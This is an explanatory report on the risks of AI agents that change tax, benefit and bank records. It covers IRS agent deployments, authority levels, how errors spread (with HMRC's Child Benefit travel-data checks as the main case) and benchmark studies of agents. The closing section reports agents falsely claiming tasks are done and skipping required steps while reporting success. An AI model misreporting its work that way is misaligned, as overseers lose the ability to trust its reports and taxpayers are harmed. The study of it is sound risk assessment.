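# Assessing the risks of AI agents that change tax, benefit and financial records

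## Administrative record systems and the agents being connected to them

Tax agencies, benefit offices and banks keep their accounts in databases. A single entry can determine whether a family gets a refund, a pension goes out on Friday, or part of someone's wages goes straight to the tax office. Some of these organisations have begun to connect AI agents to the software used with these accounts. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. Most of the agents that governments have made public so far search and summarise files. An agent that is also allowed to change entries poses a different risk, and the size of that risk depends on the record and on what the agent is permitted to do to it.

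### How a tax account works

A system of record is the database an organisation treats as authoritative for a fact, such as what a taxpayer owes. When a copy in another system disagrees with it, staff go by the system of record and correct the copy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, keeps one large set of copies in its Compliance Data Warehouse, which supplies data for choosing returns to audit. The IRS warns users not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, an account of an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog.

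The source systems are old. The IRS keeps individuals' accounts in its Individual Master File and companies' accounts in its Business Master File, whose programming language is 60 years old, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each account is a running ledger in which every event adds a dated line with a code and an amount, and the balance is the sum of the amounts.

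Suppose a taxpayer files a return in March stating that her tax is $5,000. The agency's computers check the return and post the tax to her account. Under the Internal Revenue Code, the agency assesses tax by recording the liability, so this posting is itself the assessment, the legal step that makes collection possible. The agency also credits her account with the $6,200 her employer withheld from her pay, and refunds the difference. In the autumn, a bank's report shows interest that she forgot to declare, and after an exchange of letters the agency posts an adjustment of $300.

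| Event | Entry | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Return processed, tax assessed | +$5,000 | $5,000 owed |
| Credit for tax withheld from wages | −$6,200 | $1,200 in her favour |
| Refund issued | +$1,200 | $0 |
| Adjustment for undeclared interest | +$300 | $300 owed |

The last line triggers a notice, a letter that gives the amount, a deadline and instructions for disputing it. If she does not pay, interest accrues and collection can begin.

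Other systems feed this ledger and draw on it. Employers and banks report wages and interest, Treasury's payment system sends refunds, and state tax agencies and the federal student-aid application use federal tax data. Bogage reported in January 2026, in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season*, that the IRS would also connect dozens of separate internal data systems and drop an earlier plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe. Such links save staff from searching several screens, but they can also let a program with access to one system reach records in others.

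Benefit offices and banks keep the same kind of ledger but use different terms for the entries. A benefit office records an award where a tax agency would record an assessment, and a bank records a deposit where a tax agency would record a credit.

### From a tool call to a write

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions in ordinary software, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Given a task, the model generates a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. A surrounding program runs the function and passes the result back to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message.

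Suppose an agent is handling the forgotten interest. It calls one tool to look up the account and another to fetch the bank's report, neither of which changes any record. It then calls a third tool, `post_adjustment`, with the taxpayer's number, the tax year, the amount of $300 and a reason code. The tool sends these values to the database, which checks that the account exists, the year is open and the amount is a number. If the values pass, the database commits the entry. This makes the call a write, meaning any action that creates, changes or deletes an entry in a system of record. The checks cover only the form of the values, so they can't establish whether the interest was the taxpayer's or her brother's.

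Tax offices have used conventional software to post routine entries unattended for decades. That software follows rules written in advance, so the same return produces the same posting every time. An agent chooses the tool and the values based on its reading of letters, case notes and records, so two letters that mean the same thing may lead to different calls. The IRS (2026) AI policy, which took effect in February, counts an "intelligent software agent" as AI but excludes robotic process automation, meaning software bots whose behaviour people have defined entirely by rules. The policy therefore does not cover a rule-based bot that posts entries to accounts, although such a bot can also post wrong entries.

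What an agent can do depends on its tools and its login. Even if developers instruct it never to alter an account, an agent with a `post_adjustment` tool and working credentials can still do so. If they remove the tool and make the login read-only, the agent cannot post the adjustment, whatever text it generates, unless a security flaw lets it.

### Four authority levels

An authority level describes how far the agent's permission goes.

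| Authority level | What the agent may do | Tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up records, search and summarise | It gathers the letters and payments in a dispute for an appeals officer |
| Draft for a person | Prepare an entry or letter that a person then makes or sends | It fills in an adjustment form, and an examiner checks it and keys in the figures |
| Write after approval | Send a write, which software holds until a person approves it | It proposes cancelling a late-filing penalty, and an employee's click posts the change |
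| Write alone | Send a write that takes effect at once | It reads a taxpayer's letter and posts a $300 adjustment that nobody has looked at |

The two middle levels can look alike because in both an employee looks at something the agent prepared, but they differ in who makes the entry. In one, an examiner types the figures from a draft into the ledger, and so at least handles each value. In the other, an employee sees a description of the change and clicks to approve it, and the tool then sends the actual values, which may not match the description.

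One agent can also have several levels. It might read accounts, draft letters and save case notes without asking anyone. It is sensible to list the level of each tool and judge the whole agent by the highest. The list should include saving case notes. If officials treat the case file as the authoritative history of a dispute, an agent that saves its summary there has written to the record, even though no balance has changed.

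Four further terms serve to size the risk of a given write:

- Likelihood is how often the agent makes that particular mistake.
- Severity is how much harm the mistake does to the people affected.
- Detection is the chance that a person or a check catches it before the harm is done.
- Reversibility is how fully, and at what cost, the organisation can put people back where they stood.

A single number can't capture the risk of an agent's errors, because equally frequent errors can differ in how easily they are noticed and reversed. A clerk can correct a wrong address in seconds, but until then notices go to a stranger's house, and the taxpayer who would have complained never sees them. A wrong refund is easy to spot in the ledger, but the money may already be gone. Letting an agent change records without review, rather than only draft changes, doesn't necessarily make it err more often, but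 it removes the examiner who might have caught its errors.

### What the IRS has deployed

The IRS began using AI agents in November 2025, when it adopted Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* named three offices where they would be used: the Office of Chief Counsel, the agency's legal department; the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people whose problems ordinary channels have not solved; and the Office of Appeals, which hears disputes. The agents were to summarise cases and search for material. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive vice president, told Axios that they are not allowed to make final decisions or disburse funds.

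Summary and search are read-only. Tatum's two limits rule out the most alarming outcomes, but they may not cover changing an address, pausing collection or adding a note to a case file. Each of these alters a record without obviously being a final decision or a disbursement. Nothing suggests that the IRS's agents do these things, but a supplier's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a published list of tools and permissions, and it does not rule them out.

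In a later interview with MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet, Tatum said that an agent called Case Advocacy Librarian was live at a government agency, which he did not name. The agent has access to the documentation that a department needs for tax advocacy. This fits the Taxpayer Advocate Service, though Tatum did not confirm it. As described, this agent also reads information rather than changing it.

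The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The January 2026 edition lists two IRS tools that Treasury describes as agentic. Both were still at the pre-deployment stage, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

One of them, Zero Paper AI Routing for Digitalization, would determine where a taxpayer's mail goes after staff or contractors scan it. Treasury says the tool might route each document as it comes through or generate the tables of routing rules that other software follows. The first use would be writing alone in the mail system unless someone confirms every decision, while the second is closer to drafting. Neither changes a balance directly, but a dispute letter sent to the wrong queue can leave a wrong balance uncorrected.

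The other tool, the IRS IaaP Accelerator, would inspect the code that configures the agency's cloud servers and flag security and compliance failures for employees to review. Treasury describes its output as recommendations, explanations and "bounded decisions", with a human accountable at every level. That description mostly fits drafting, but it could also cover writing changes that a human has approved. Because the tool works on infrastructure, a mistake would affect taxpayers' accounts only indirectly.

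Agentforce is not one of these two tools, although the IRS had announced it two months earlier. Treasury may have listed it under another label. GAO explains that agencies may also leave some common commercial products and sensitive uses out of public reporting. Either way, the two entries marked agentic are not a full list of the agency's agents.

The IRS is piloting an agent that assembles potential fraud cases for employees to decide, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. It is also assessing whether AI could sort identity-theft cases by complexity and help assign them. Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases* put the inventory of tax-related identity-theft cases at 256,988 in late July 2026 and found no report that such a system was running.

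The AI closest to the ledger may not be an agent, so an assessment limited to agents with write tools would miss two ways that AI could introduce errors. In the IRS inventory of June 2025, GAO found four AI uses in development that extract data from scanned paper tax forms. If such a tool misreads a digit, the error could enter the account looking exactly like something the taxpayer wrote. Several other uses read the agency's legacy code and draft modern replacements for it, including one that focuses on the Business Master File. If programmers put a faulty draft into service, it could change how the system handles every account it holds.

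Staffing affects how long the present limits will last. The IRS workforce fell from about 100,000 to about 75,000 during 2025, according to Axios. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reported in October that headcount had stayed mostly flat since, despite more than 4,000 hires. Every approval step takes an employee's time, so an agency with fewer employees and a large backlog has a continuing reason to let the agent go one level higher.

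### Why the IRS counts differ

Reports on AI at the IRS give totals that seem to contradict one another. They count different things at different dates.

| Date of count | Number | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 126 | All active uses in the internal inventory | GAO |
| June 2025 | 61 | The part of the 126 that the IRS could publish | GAO |
| December 2025 | 225 | Uses in the inventory, with no breakdown | TIGTA, as reported by ExecutiveGov |
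| January 2026 | 61 | IRS entries in Treasury's public inventory | FedScoop |

The unit in every row is the use case, which the IRS defines as a specific scenario in which it designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. One use case may contain several models. A chatbot, a fraud-scoring model and an agent with a write tool would each add one to the total, so the total does not show how many agents exist or what they may change.

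GAO counted a use as "active" at every stage short of retirement, and 77 of the 126 active uses were still in development. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as sensitive or as research exempt from public reporting, which leaves the 61 publishable uses. Treasury's public inventory seven months later also had 61 IRS entries, but they may not be the same ones, because the IRS asked its offices for comprehensive updates in August 2025. In a supplement to its report, GAO (2026) gives details of 57 publishable uses, slightly fewer than the 61.

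The figure of 225 is the hardest to explain. It may include retired projects, which the IRS policy of February 2026 requires staff to keep in the inventory, but these cannot account for much of the gap on their own. In June 2025 the IRS labelled nine uses as permanently retired and 14 as paused. Adding all 23 to the 126 gives only 149, which leaves 76 entries unexplained. Some are presumably new projects. Others may be old ones that surfaced after the August request, because the IRS has often registered AI late. GAO found 43 uses that began before August 2022 but did not reach the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The rise from 126 to 225 is therefore poor evidence that the IRS nearly doubled its use of AI in six months.

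For anyone judging risk, omissions from the inventory are more serious than harmless extra entries, such as one for a cancelled chatbot, because a missing entry may mean that the agency's AI governance staff do not know the tool exists. GAO identified several AI tools, contracted to help build criminal cases, that were not in the inventory.

### Banks and other governments

There is much less public evidence about agents outside the IRS. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments, describes an agent that Virginia used to scan regulatory documents and another, built by the AI company Anthropic, that Boston's chief information officer uses to analyse city data. As described, both agents read information without changing it. In Britain, Thames Valley Police has an agent named Bobbi that handles contacts from the public. Tatum told MeriTalk that Bobbi cut the cost of a contact to about 26 cents,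 compared with $5 to $6 for a call to a government call centre, but he did not say that it could change records.

None of these organisations is a bank, a payments firm, or a tax or benefit agency outside the United States. The evidence does not show what authority level agents have at those other kinds of organisation, and the American pattern is not a reliable guide to it. For example, a hypothetical bank that let an agent refund a disputed card charge would have moved from letting it read records to letting it change them in a single routine service.

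More than half of US federal agencies intend to run pilots of AI agents, according to PYMNTS, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting an agent off.

None of the published material from the IRS, Treasury, their auditors or Salesforce shows an AI agent writing to taxpayer accounts without a person's approval. The IRS also forbids its staff to use AI output in government business unless a person has directly reviewed it for accuracy, which on its face rules out an agent that writes alone. Staff can be disciplined for breaking this rule, but the rule does not by itself block an agent's tool call. The IRS left 65 of its 126 active AI uses out of public reporting, so outsiders can say little about what those 65 are permitted to do.

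## How one wrong record causes others

Error propagation is the spread of one wrong entry into other records, decisions and payments that rely on it. It is different from the error rate, which is the share of an agent's writes that are wrong. If an agent misspells one street name in 50, its error rate is high, but most letters to those addresses will still arrive. Another agent might wrongly mark only one living pensioner in 100,000 as dead, yet that entry can stop her pension, and other offices that receive the date of death may stop their own payments.

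Testing what share of entries an agent gets right measures only its error rate. To judge how errors spread, an assessor also has to find out which people and programs use each field the agent can change, and what they do when the value changes.

### Four routes

The simplest way for an error to spread is by copying. Suppose the agent handling the forgotten interest enters it with an extra zero, so the taxpayer's account shows ten times the interest she earned. Copies of that figure could trigger an IRS audit, raise her state tax bill or reduce her son's student aid. Even if the IRS later corrects her account, each copy stays wrong until an update overwrites it or somebody fixes it by hand. This is one reason an error's spread is harder to reverse than the original entry.

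A wrong entry can also set off automatic consequences. The extra zero raises the balance she owes, which can lead to a notice, interest and collection. Each of these steps depends only on the balance, so nobody has to look at the bank's report again. Each step also adds a line or a letter to the file, so after three months the debt looks better documented than it did on the first day.

The third route is repetition, where one fault affects every case in a batch. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax agency, used wrong State Pension amounts in certain tax calculations. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that about 3.2 million people would get back around £19.3 million in total. He called it a historical error and did not link it to AI. The repayments cover tax years back to 2020–21 and average about £6 a person. Few people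 would notice or report an overcharge that small, so a fault of this kind can run for years. HMRC can't reliably trace cases from before 2020–21, and anyone overcharged earlier has to come forward with evidence.

Finally, an agent may read a wrong entry and treat it as fact. It can then make no mistakes of its own and still produce a wrong result.

### Estimating the number of wrong records

A rough estimate of how many wrong entries an agent will leave behind before anyone stops it is:

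wrong records = writes per day × error rate × days until detection

In a hypothetical case, an agent posts 3,000 adjustments a day, 1% of them are wrong, and nobody notices for 30 days. This leaves 3,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 900 wrong accounts. A clerk who makes 40 adjustments a day, with the same error rate and delay, leaves 40 × 0.01 × 30 = 12.

To get the agent down to 12 at the same speed, the agency would have to cut the agent's error rate to about one in 7,500 or catch the fault in less than half a day. Catching it sooner is often more realistic, because the agency can choose how often to check but can't directly set how many mistakes a language model makes.

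The comparison with one clerk is a little unfair, because it would take 75 clerks to post 3,000 adjustments a day, and together they would also leave 900 wrong accounts. But 75 people tend to make different mistakes, and one of them may spot another's. An agent is more likely to make the same mistake on every similar case. These correlated errors matter in the worked assessment later.

The estimate leaves out the consequences of each wrong entry. If every wrong adjustment leads to a notice, an interest charge and a withheld refund, the 900 wrong accounts produce 2,700 further wrong items. The estimate should also count every day until posting stops, so an office that suspects a fault on day 20 but keeps posting until day 30 should use 30.

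### HMRC's Child Benefit checks

The best-documented recent case of one wrong record causing others in a benefit system comes from HMRC, the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. But after HMRC makes an award, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a claimant who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving the money for years. The main account of HMRC's response is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

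From March to December 2024, HMRC ran a pilot to check its claimants against travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

HMRC checked the matches before suspending payments. It first dropped 79 cases for reasons such as the claimant having died or being posted abroad as a public servant. Experienced staff then looked in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, for signs that claimants still had jobs in Britain. That removed another 527 cases. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence that they lived in the country.

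HMRC found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It took the result as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry. But the other 39%, or 1,411 families, were eligible and had lost their payments while they proved it. The method therefore already had a high error rate when HMRC decided to expand it.

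### What changed at scale

The first full rollout began in August 2025, and three things were different.

HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. It had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, because a payment may be an occupational pension or come from an employer with offices abroad, and HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff.

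HMRC also sent a longer form to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The pilot's form had 14 questions and the new one had 73, some of them about a partner's nationality and job. HMRC had not tested the new form. It couldn't tell the auditors how many people received it but believed they were the majority.

The last change was accidental, when the Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. HMRC only found out after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. But the longer window changed what a match meant. It made HMRC more likely, for example, to question a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

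Operational staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of changing it.

By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every one. Many of the matches were wrong for reasons HMRC already knew about. The travel data came mostly from information airlines submit before departure, so it could include people who never boarded. It also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly back to Dublin and drive across the border, which leaves no record of their arrival. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) concerned people who turned out to be eligible.

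The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The original record correctly showed that she had booked a flight, but it was treated in the travel data as a departure. Because there was no matching return flight, she appeared to have been abroad for a long time, which raised doubt about where she lived. HMRC then stopped her Child Benefit.

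### How long HMRC took to notice

For the first seven weeks the rollout was small, and HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in total. It then scaled up quickly.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 85 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 141 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
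| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, as calls mounted and journalists and MPs began to ask questions, but it didn't stop opening enquiries until the end of the month. Its busiest week fell in between, and it opened about 9,800 enquiries, two-fifths of the total, in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October. The estimate therefore has to count the days until the changes to records stop.

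HMRC may not have been able to see the problem in the call figures much earlier. It expected more calls as it sent more letters, and calls as a share of active enquiries had already reached 10% in August. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. But HMRC had no targets or direct measures for how claimants were faring. It also gave claimants a month to reply, so evidence from people whose payments it had wrongly suspended was bound to arrive late.

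Stopping did limit the damage. The Home Office had sent 40,537 matches for this rollout, and HMRC postponed the ones it had not started. After the initial checks, nearly 14,700 people remained whose payments HMRC had not suspended.

HMRC then ran a simpler version of the PAYE check on the open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. Of the enquiries into families later confirmed as eligible, HMRC had closed 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December.

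HMRC estimated that the scheme's first rollout saved £60 million gross, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year. The saving per ineligible claim was about £6,300 in both figures, so the shortfall came from finding fewer of these claims, around 9,500 instead of 20,475. HMRC had not yet worked out how much it spent on correcting the problems.

### How many families were wrongly suspended

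Published counts of the eligible families who lost their payments range from over 8,000 to over 17,000, though all concern the same 23,794 enquiries. The lowest comes from a National Audit Office press release. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives about 13,700, and Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives 17,048. A minister's answer in Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025), gives an earlier figure of 14,994.

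| Date of count | Eligible families | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | HMRC later revised it to about 10,800 |
| 31 December 2025 | 17,048 | HMRC later revised it to about 12,800 |
| Reported 13 March 2026 | About 13,700 | Corrected count, with about 500 cases open |
| April 2026 | 8,829 | Leaves out 5,327 cases that the PAYE check cleared |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | Includes those 5,327 |
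| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | Latest count, with about 100 cases open |

HMRC's count of over 17,000 errors was wrong because it included cases that HMRC had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises HMRC's letter correcting the figure. Before the correction, the wrong figure had spread by copying to MPs and the press.

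The press release gives no explanation for its figure of over 8,000, but the figure is consistent with the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry. That group excludes the 5,327 people cleared by the PAYE check, who had also lost their payments because HMRC ran the check after suspending payments. Any count of the families the scheme affected should include them.

Marks (2026) gives the latest and best figures in a letter to the Treasury Committee, with about 14,400 families (60%) eligible and about 9,300 (39%) ineligible.

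Both numbers are uncertain. The auditors thought that accepting confirmation by telephone had probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. The count of ineligible claimants may be too high, because HMRC ends the payments of people who don't reply, and these may include eligible families who never opened the letter. That count rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, and much of the rise probably came from closing the cases of people who hadn't replied.

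The order in which cases closed also made the early percentages misleading. Eligible families had good reason to call immediately, so they made up most of the first results. In HMRC's corrected figures, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% by December to 41% by February. An agency that tests an AI agent on the first complaints it receives could misjudge the agent's error rate in the same way.

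### HMRC's defence and the second rollout

HMRC had good reason to check where claimants live. It estimates that fraud and error lead to £270 million a year in Child Benefit overpayments, and undeclared moves abroad are among the main causes. It considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically instead, which would have inconvenienced millions of people. The first rollout of the checks reached about 0.3% of claimants. HMRC says that through it, it also identified about 9,300 people who were receiving money they were not entitled to.

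HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging and backdated the payments it restored. Marks apologised in November 2025, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC also points out that few people complained and that by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 claimants, totalling £3,200.

Those last figures are weak evidence that the harm was small. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and parents who had just answered 73 questions may not have wanted to fill in another form. Backdated payments came too late to buy food in the weeks when families had no money, and HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. HMRC had also been too confident in the method. In mid-November it still expected to find about 64% of the cases ineligible, according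 to internal documents that The Detail obtained.

The second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC restored the PAYE check at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, and left out people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland and children born after the supposed absence. The first form now has at most 18 questions, and claimants can send their evidence online. HMRC started with 50 new cases a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled each one, and then increased the number.

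The PAYE check can't clear people who are self-employed or who live on benefits, and The Detail reports that these groups make up most of the cases.

HMRC helped eligible families most by changing what it does after a match. It now writes first and keeps paying. It suspends payments only if the claimant hasn't replied within a month, and then allows another month before it decides. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, according to Marks, and just under half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. About half were therefore still eligible, which is not a huge improvement on 60%. But an eligible family that answers the first letter now loses only some time and keeps its payments, so HMRC has reduced the further errors that a wrong match causes far more than it has reduced the error rate.

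Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel data. The length of this period changed by accident in 2025. This time, HMRC plans safeguards against questioning people about absences from before their award began.

### What carries over to an agent

No AI agent was involved in this case. The Home Office matched two sets of data, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to open each enquiry and suspend each payment. The case shows that having a person make every decision gives little protection when that person has the same faulty data and no instruction to check other sources. It can't be used to estimate how often a language model would misread a travel record.

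An agent might have done better at the PAYE check, which HMRC dropped because it was short of people who could interpret the records. Reading messy records is the sort of work agencies want agents to do. An agent with read-only access to PAYE might have cleared thousands of families before anyone wrote to them. Or it might have mistaken occupational pensions for wages and cleared people who had emigrated. HMRC would have had to test it on cases where it already knew the answer.

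An agent could make things much worse by working faster. HMRC's staff took about three months to open 23,794 enquiries. The hypothetical agent from the estimate, at 3,000 writes a day, would open them in eight working days. Claimants had a month to reply, so the agent could have suspended payments to every family before most of the replies came in. An agency that learns of mistakes from the people harmed by them would then find out only after the agent had processed the whole batch.

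Limiting the size of the first batch is therefore an important safeguard. An agency can let an agent post 50 changes, wait until the people affected have had time to respond, and then let it post more. HMRC ran its second rollout roughly this way. The wait has to be as long as the slowest ordinary complaint takes to arrive, because before then a lack of complaints is not evidence that the changes were correct.

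A normal-looking total is also weak evidence that the records are correct. HMRC missed the switch from one year of data to five because the match rate had stayed the same. The number of daily adjustments might likewise stay the same if a supplier updated the model behind an agent, or if somebody changed the meaning of a code in a table the agent reads. Checking a sample of cases against the original documents would be more likely to reveal the change.

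### When an agent reads the wrong entry

A wrong entry can pass from one agent to another through the case file. An agent usually starts a task knowing only what its developers have given it about the case. When it reads the file, an earlier agent's guess appears as text alongside the bank statements and official letters. This follows from how agents work, but the HMRC case can't show it because people read the files.

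Suppose HMRC had used three agents in turn. The first checks the travel data, finds no return flight, and saves a note asking whether the claimant has moved abroad. The second summarises the file and writes that she has moved abroad, citing the note as its source. The third reads the summary and drafts a letter ending her benefit. The second agent introduced the error by recording the first agent's reasonable question as a fact.

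The reference makes this mistake harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks whether the claim has a source will find a real one. Only a reviewer who reads the note will see that it was a question. Human clerks also make this mistake, but a clerk who is unsure can ask the colleague who wrote the note what she meant.

One remedy is to store the status of a statement separately from its text. One field could mark each statement as observed, inferred or confirmed, and another could hold the original evidence. The software, rather than the agent's instructions, would stop any agent from changing "inferred" to "confirmed" without a new document, and a summary would never count as evidence for what it summarises. This would slow the agency's work, because agents and staff would have to go back to the original documents before any change that could hurt someone.

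Shared reference data need even more care. Suppose a benefit office keeps a directory of landlords' bank accounts, and its agents use it to send rent directly. One agent changes a single line after misreading a letter. By the earlier estimate this is one wrong record, which sounds trivial. But if other agents make 20 payments a day using that line, and nobody notices for 30 days, the office sends 600 payments to the wrong account. For an entry like this, the number to estimate is how often others use it:

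wrong decisions = uses per day × days until detection

All 600 payments match the directory, so if the office tests the paying agents, it will find that they looked up the right landlord and copied the account number correctly. Even if it retrained or replaced them, the money would still go to the wrong account, because the error is in the directory. An agent that can edit one line of such a directory may therefore need tighter limits than one that posts hundreds of adjustments to separate accounts.

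## Agents that report work as done when it is not

An agent can report that it has posted an adjustment when it has posted nothing. Unlike a wrong entry, this leaves nothing in the record for a person to find. The office then closes the case, and the taxpayer thinks the matter is settled until a notice arrives for the unchanged balance.

A false success is an agent's report that a task is complete when the system's data show that it is not. It usually appears in the agent's closing message. The model generates that message like any other text, and nothing forces it to match what the tools returned.

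### Neighbouring failures

Suppose an agent has the job of posting the $300 adjustment for forgotten interest. Its run can end in several ways.

| Outcome | Closing message | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True success | The adjustment is posted | The ledger shows +$300 |
| False success | The adjustment is posted | The ledger shows no entry, or a different one |
| Honest failure | The tax year is closed, so the adjustment needs an employee | The ledger shows no entry |
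| Corrupt success | The adjustment is posted | The ledger shows +$300, but the agent skipped the letter that lets the taxpayer dispute it |
| Fabricated fact | The taxpayer has 90 days to appeal | The real limit is different, whatever the ledger shows |

When an agent admits that it failed, an employee has to spend some time on the problem but knows where to look. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabricated facts from false reports of success by what is needed to check them. Someone has to look up the law to catch an invented deadline, but a program can often check an agent's claim about its own work against the log of tool calls.

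Corrupt success is the hardest of these to detect from the ledger, because the entry is correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for it in runs that an existing test, tau-bench, had scored as successes. They required each run to meet six conditions, such as obeying the company's rules, describing those rules correctly and doing what the agent had announced. The share of successes that broke at least one condition ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. An AI model judged the runs, but the researchers also checked all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them.

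Those percentages don't measure harm, because they count a minor breach the same as a serious one, and minor breaches can inflate them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 runs that earned full marks. The most common breach across all of that model's runs was sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A tax office would hardly care about that but would care a great deal about a skipped dispute letter, so it has to decide which steps are mandatory before it counts breaches.

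### 9,876 customer-service runs

The largest count of false successes comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). It uses tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Barres, Dong and colleagues built tau2-bench to test customer-service agents and described it in *τ²-Bench* (2025). The agent works for a simulated airline, shop or phone company. It has written rules to follow and tools that read and change the company's database. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the result with what the task required and scores the run 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

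Advani took 9,876 scored runs by eight models from the test's public leaderboard. The models were GPT-5.2, GLM-5, and two versions each of Claude 4.5 (Opus and Sonnet), Gemini 3 (Pro and Flash) and Qwen. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. In the first set, the agent claims completion ("successfully", "has been", "refund of $"). In the second, it admits failure or hands the case over ("I cannot", "transferred to a human", "shall I proceed"). Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its message matched only the first set (616 runs), as an honest failure if it matched only the second (753), and as ambiguous if it matched both or neither (361).

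False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model had the highest share even though it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found that the model tended to reason that the action should have worked rather than look at the database.

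### What share of success reports is false

A manager with a success report on the screen doesn't know whether the run failed. The 45% therefore answers a question that she can't ask. What she needs is the share of success reports that are false, which also depends on how often the agent fails:

false share = false successes ÷ (true successes + false successes)

For the whole study, this is 616 ÷ (8,146 + 616), or about 7%. The table gives the same calculation for each domain, with the airline and retail counts derived from Advani's rounded percentages.

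| Domain | True successes | Failures | False successes | False share of success reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 11% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 424 | 12% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 0.4% |
| All | 8,146 | 1,730 | 616 | 7% |

About one in nine reports of success was false in the airline tasks, compared with one in 240 in the telecom tasks. An average across the three sets of tasks would give a manager in any of these areas a misleading idea of how often reports are false.

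The calculation assumes that every true success ended in a success report. Some tasks correctly end with the agent passing the customer to a person, so the real number of success reports is smaller and the share that are false is a little higher. The ambiguous cases could also raise this share, to about 11% if all 361 were claims of success.

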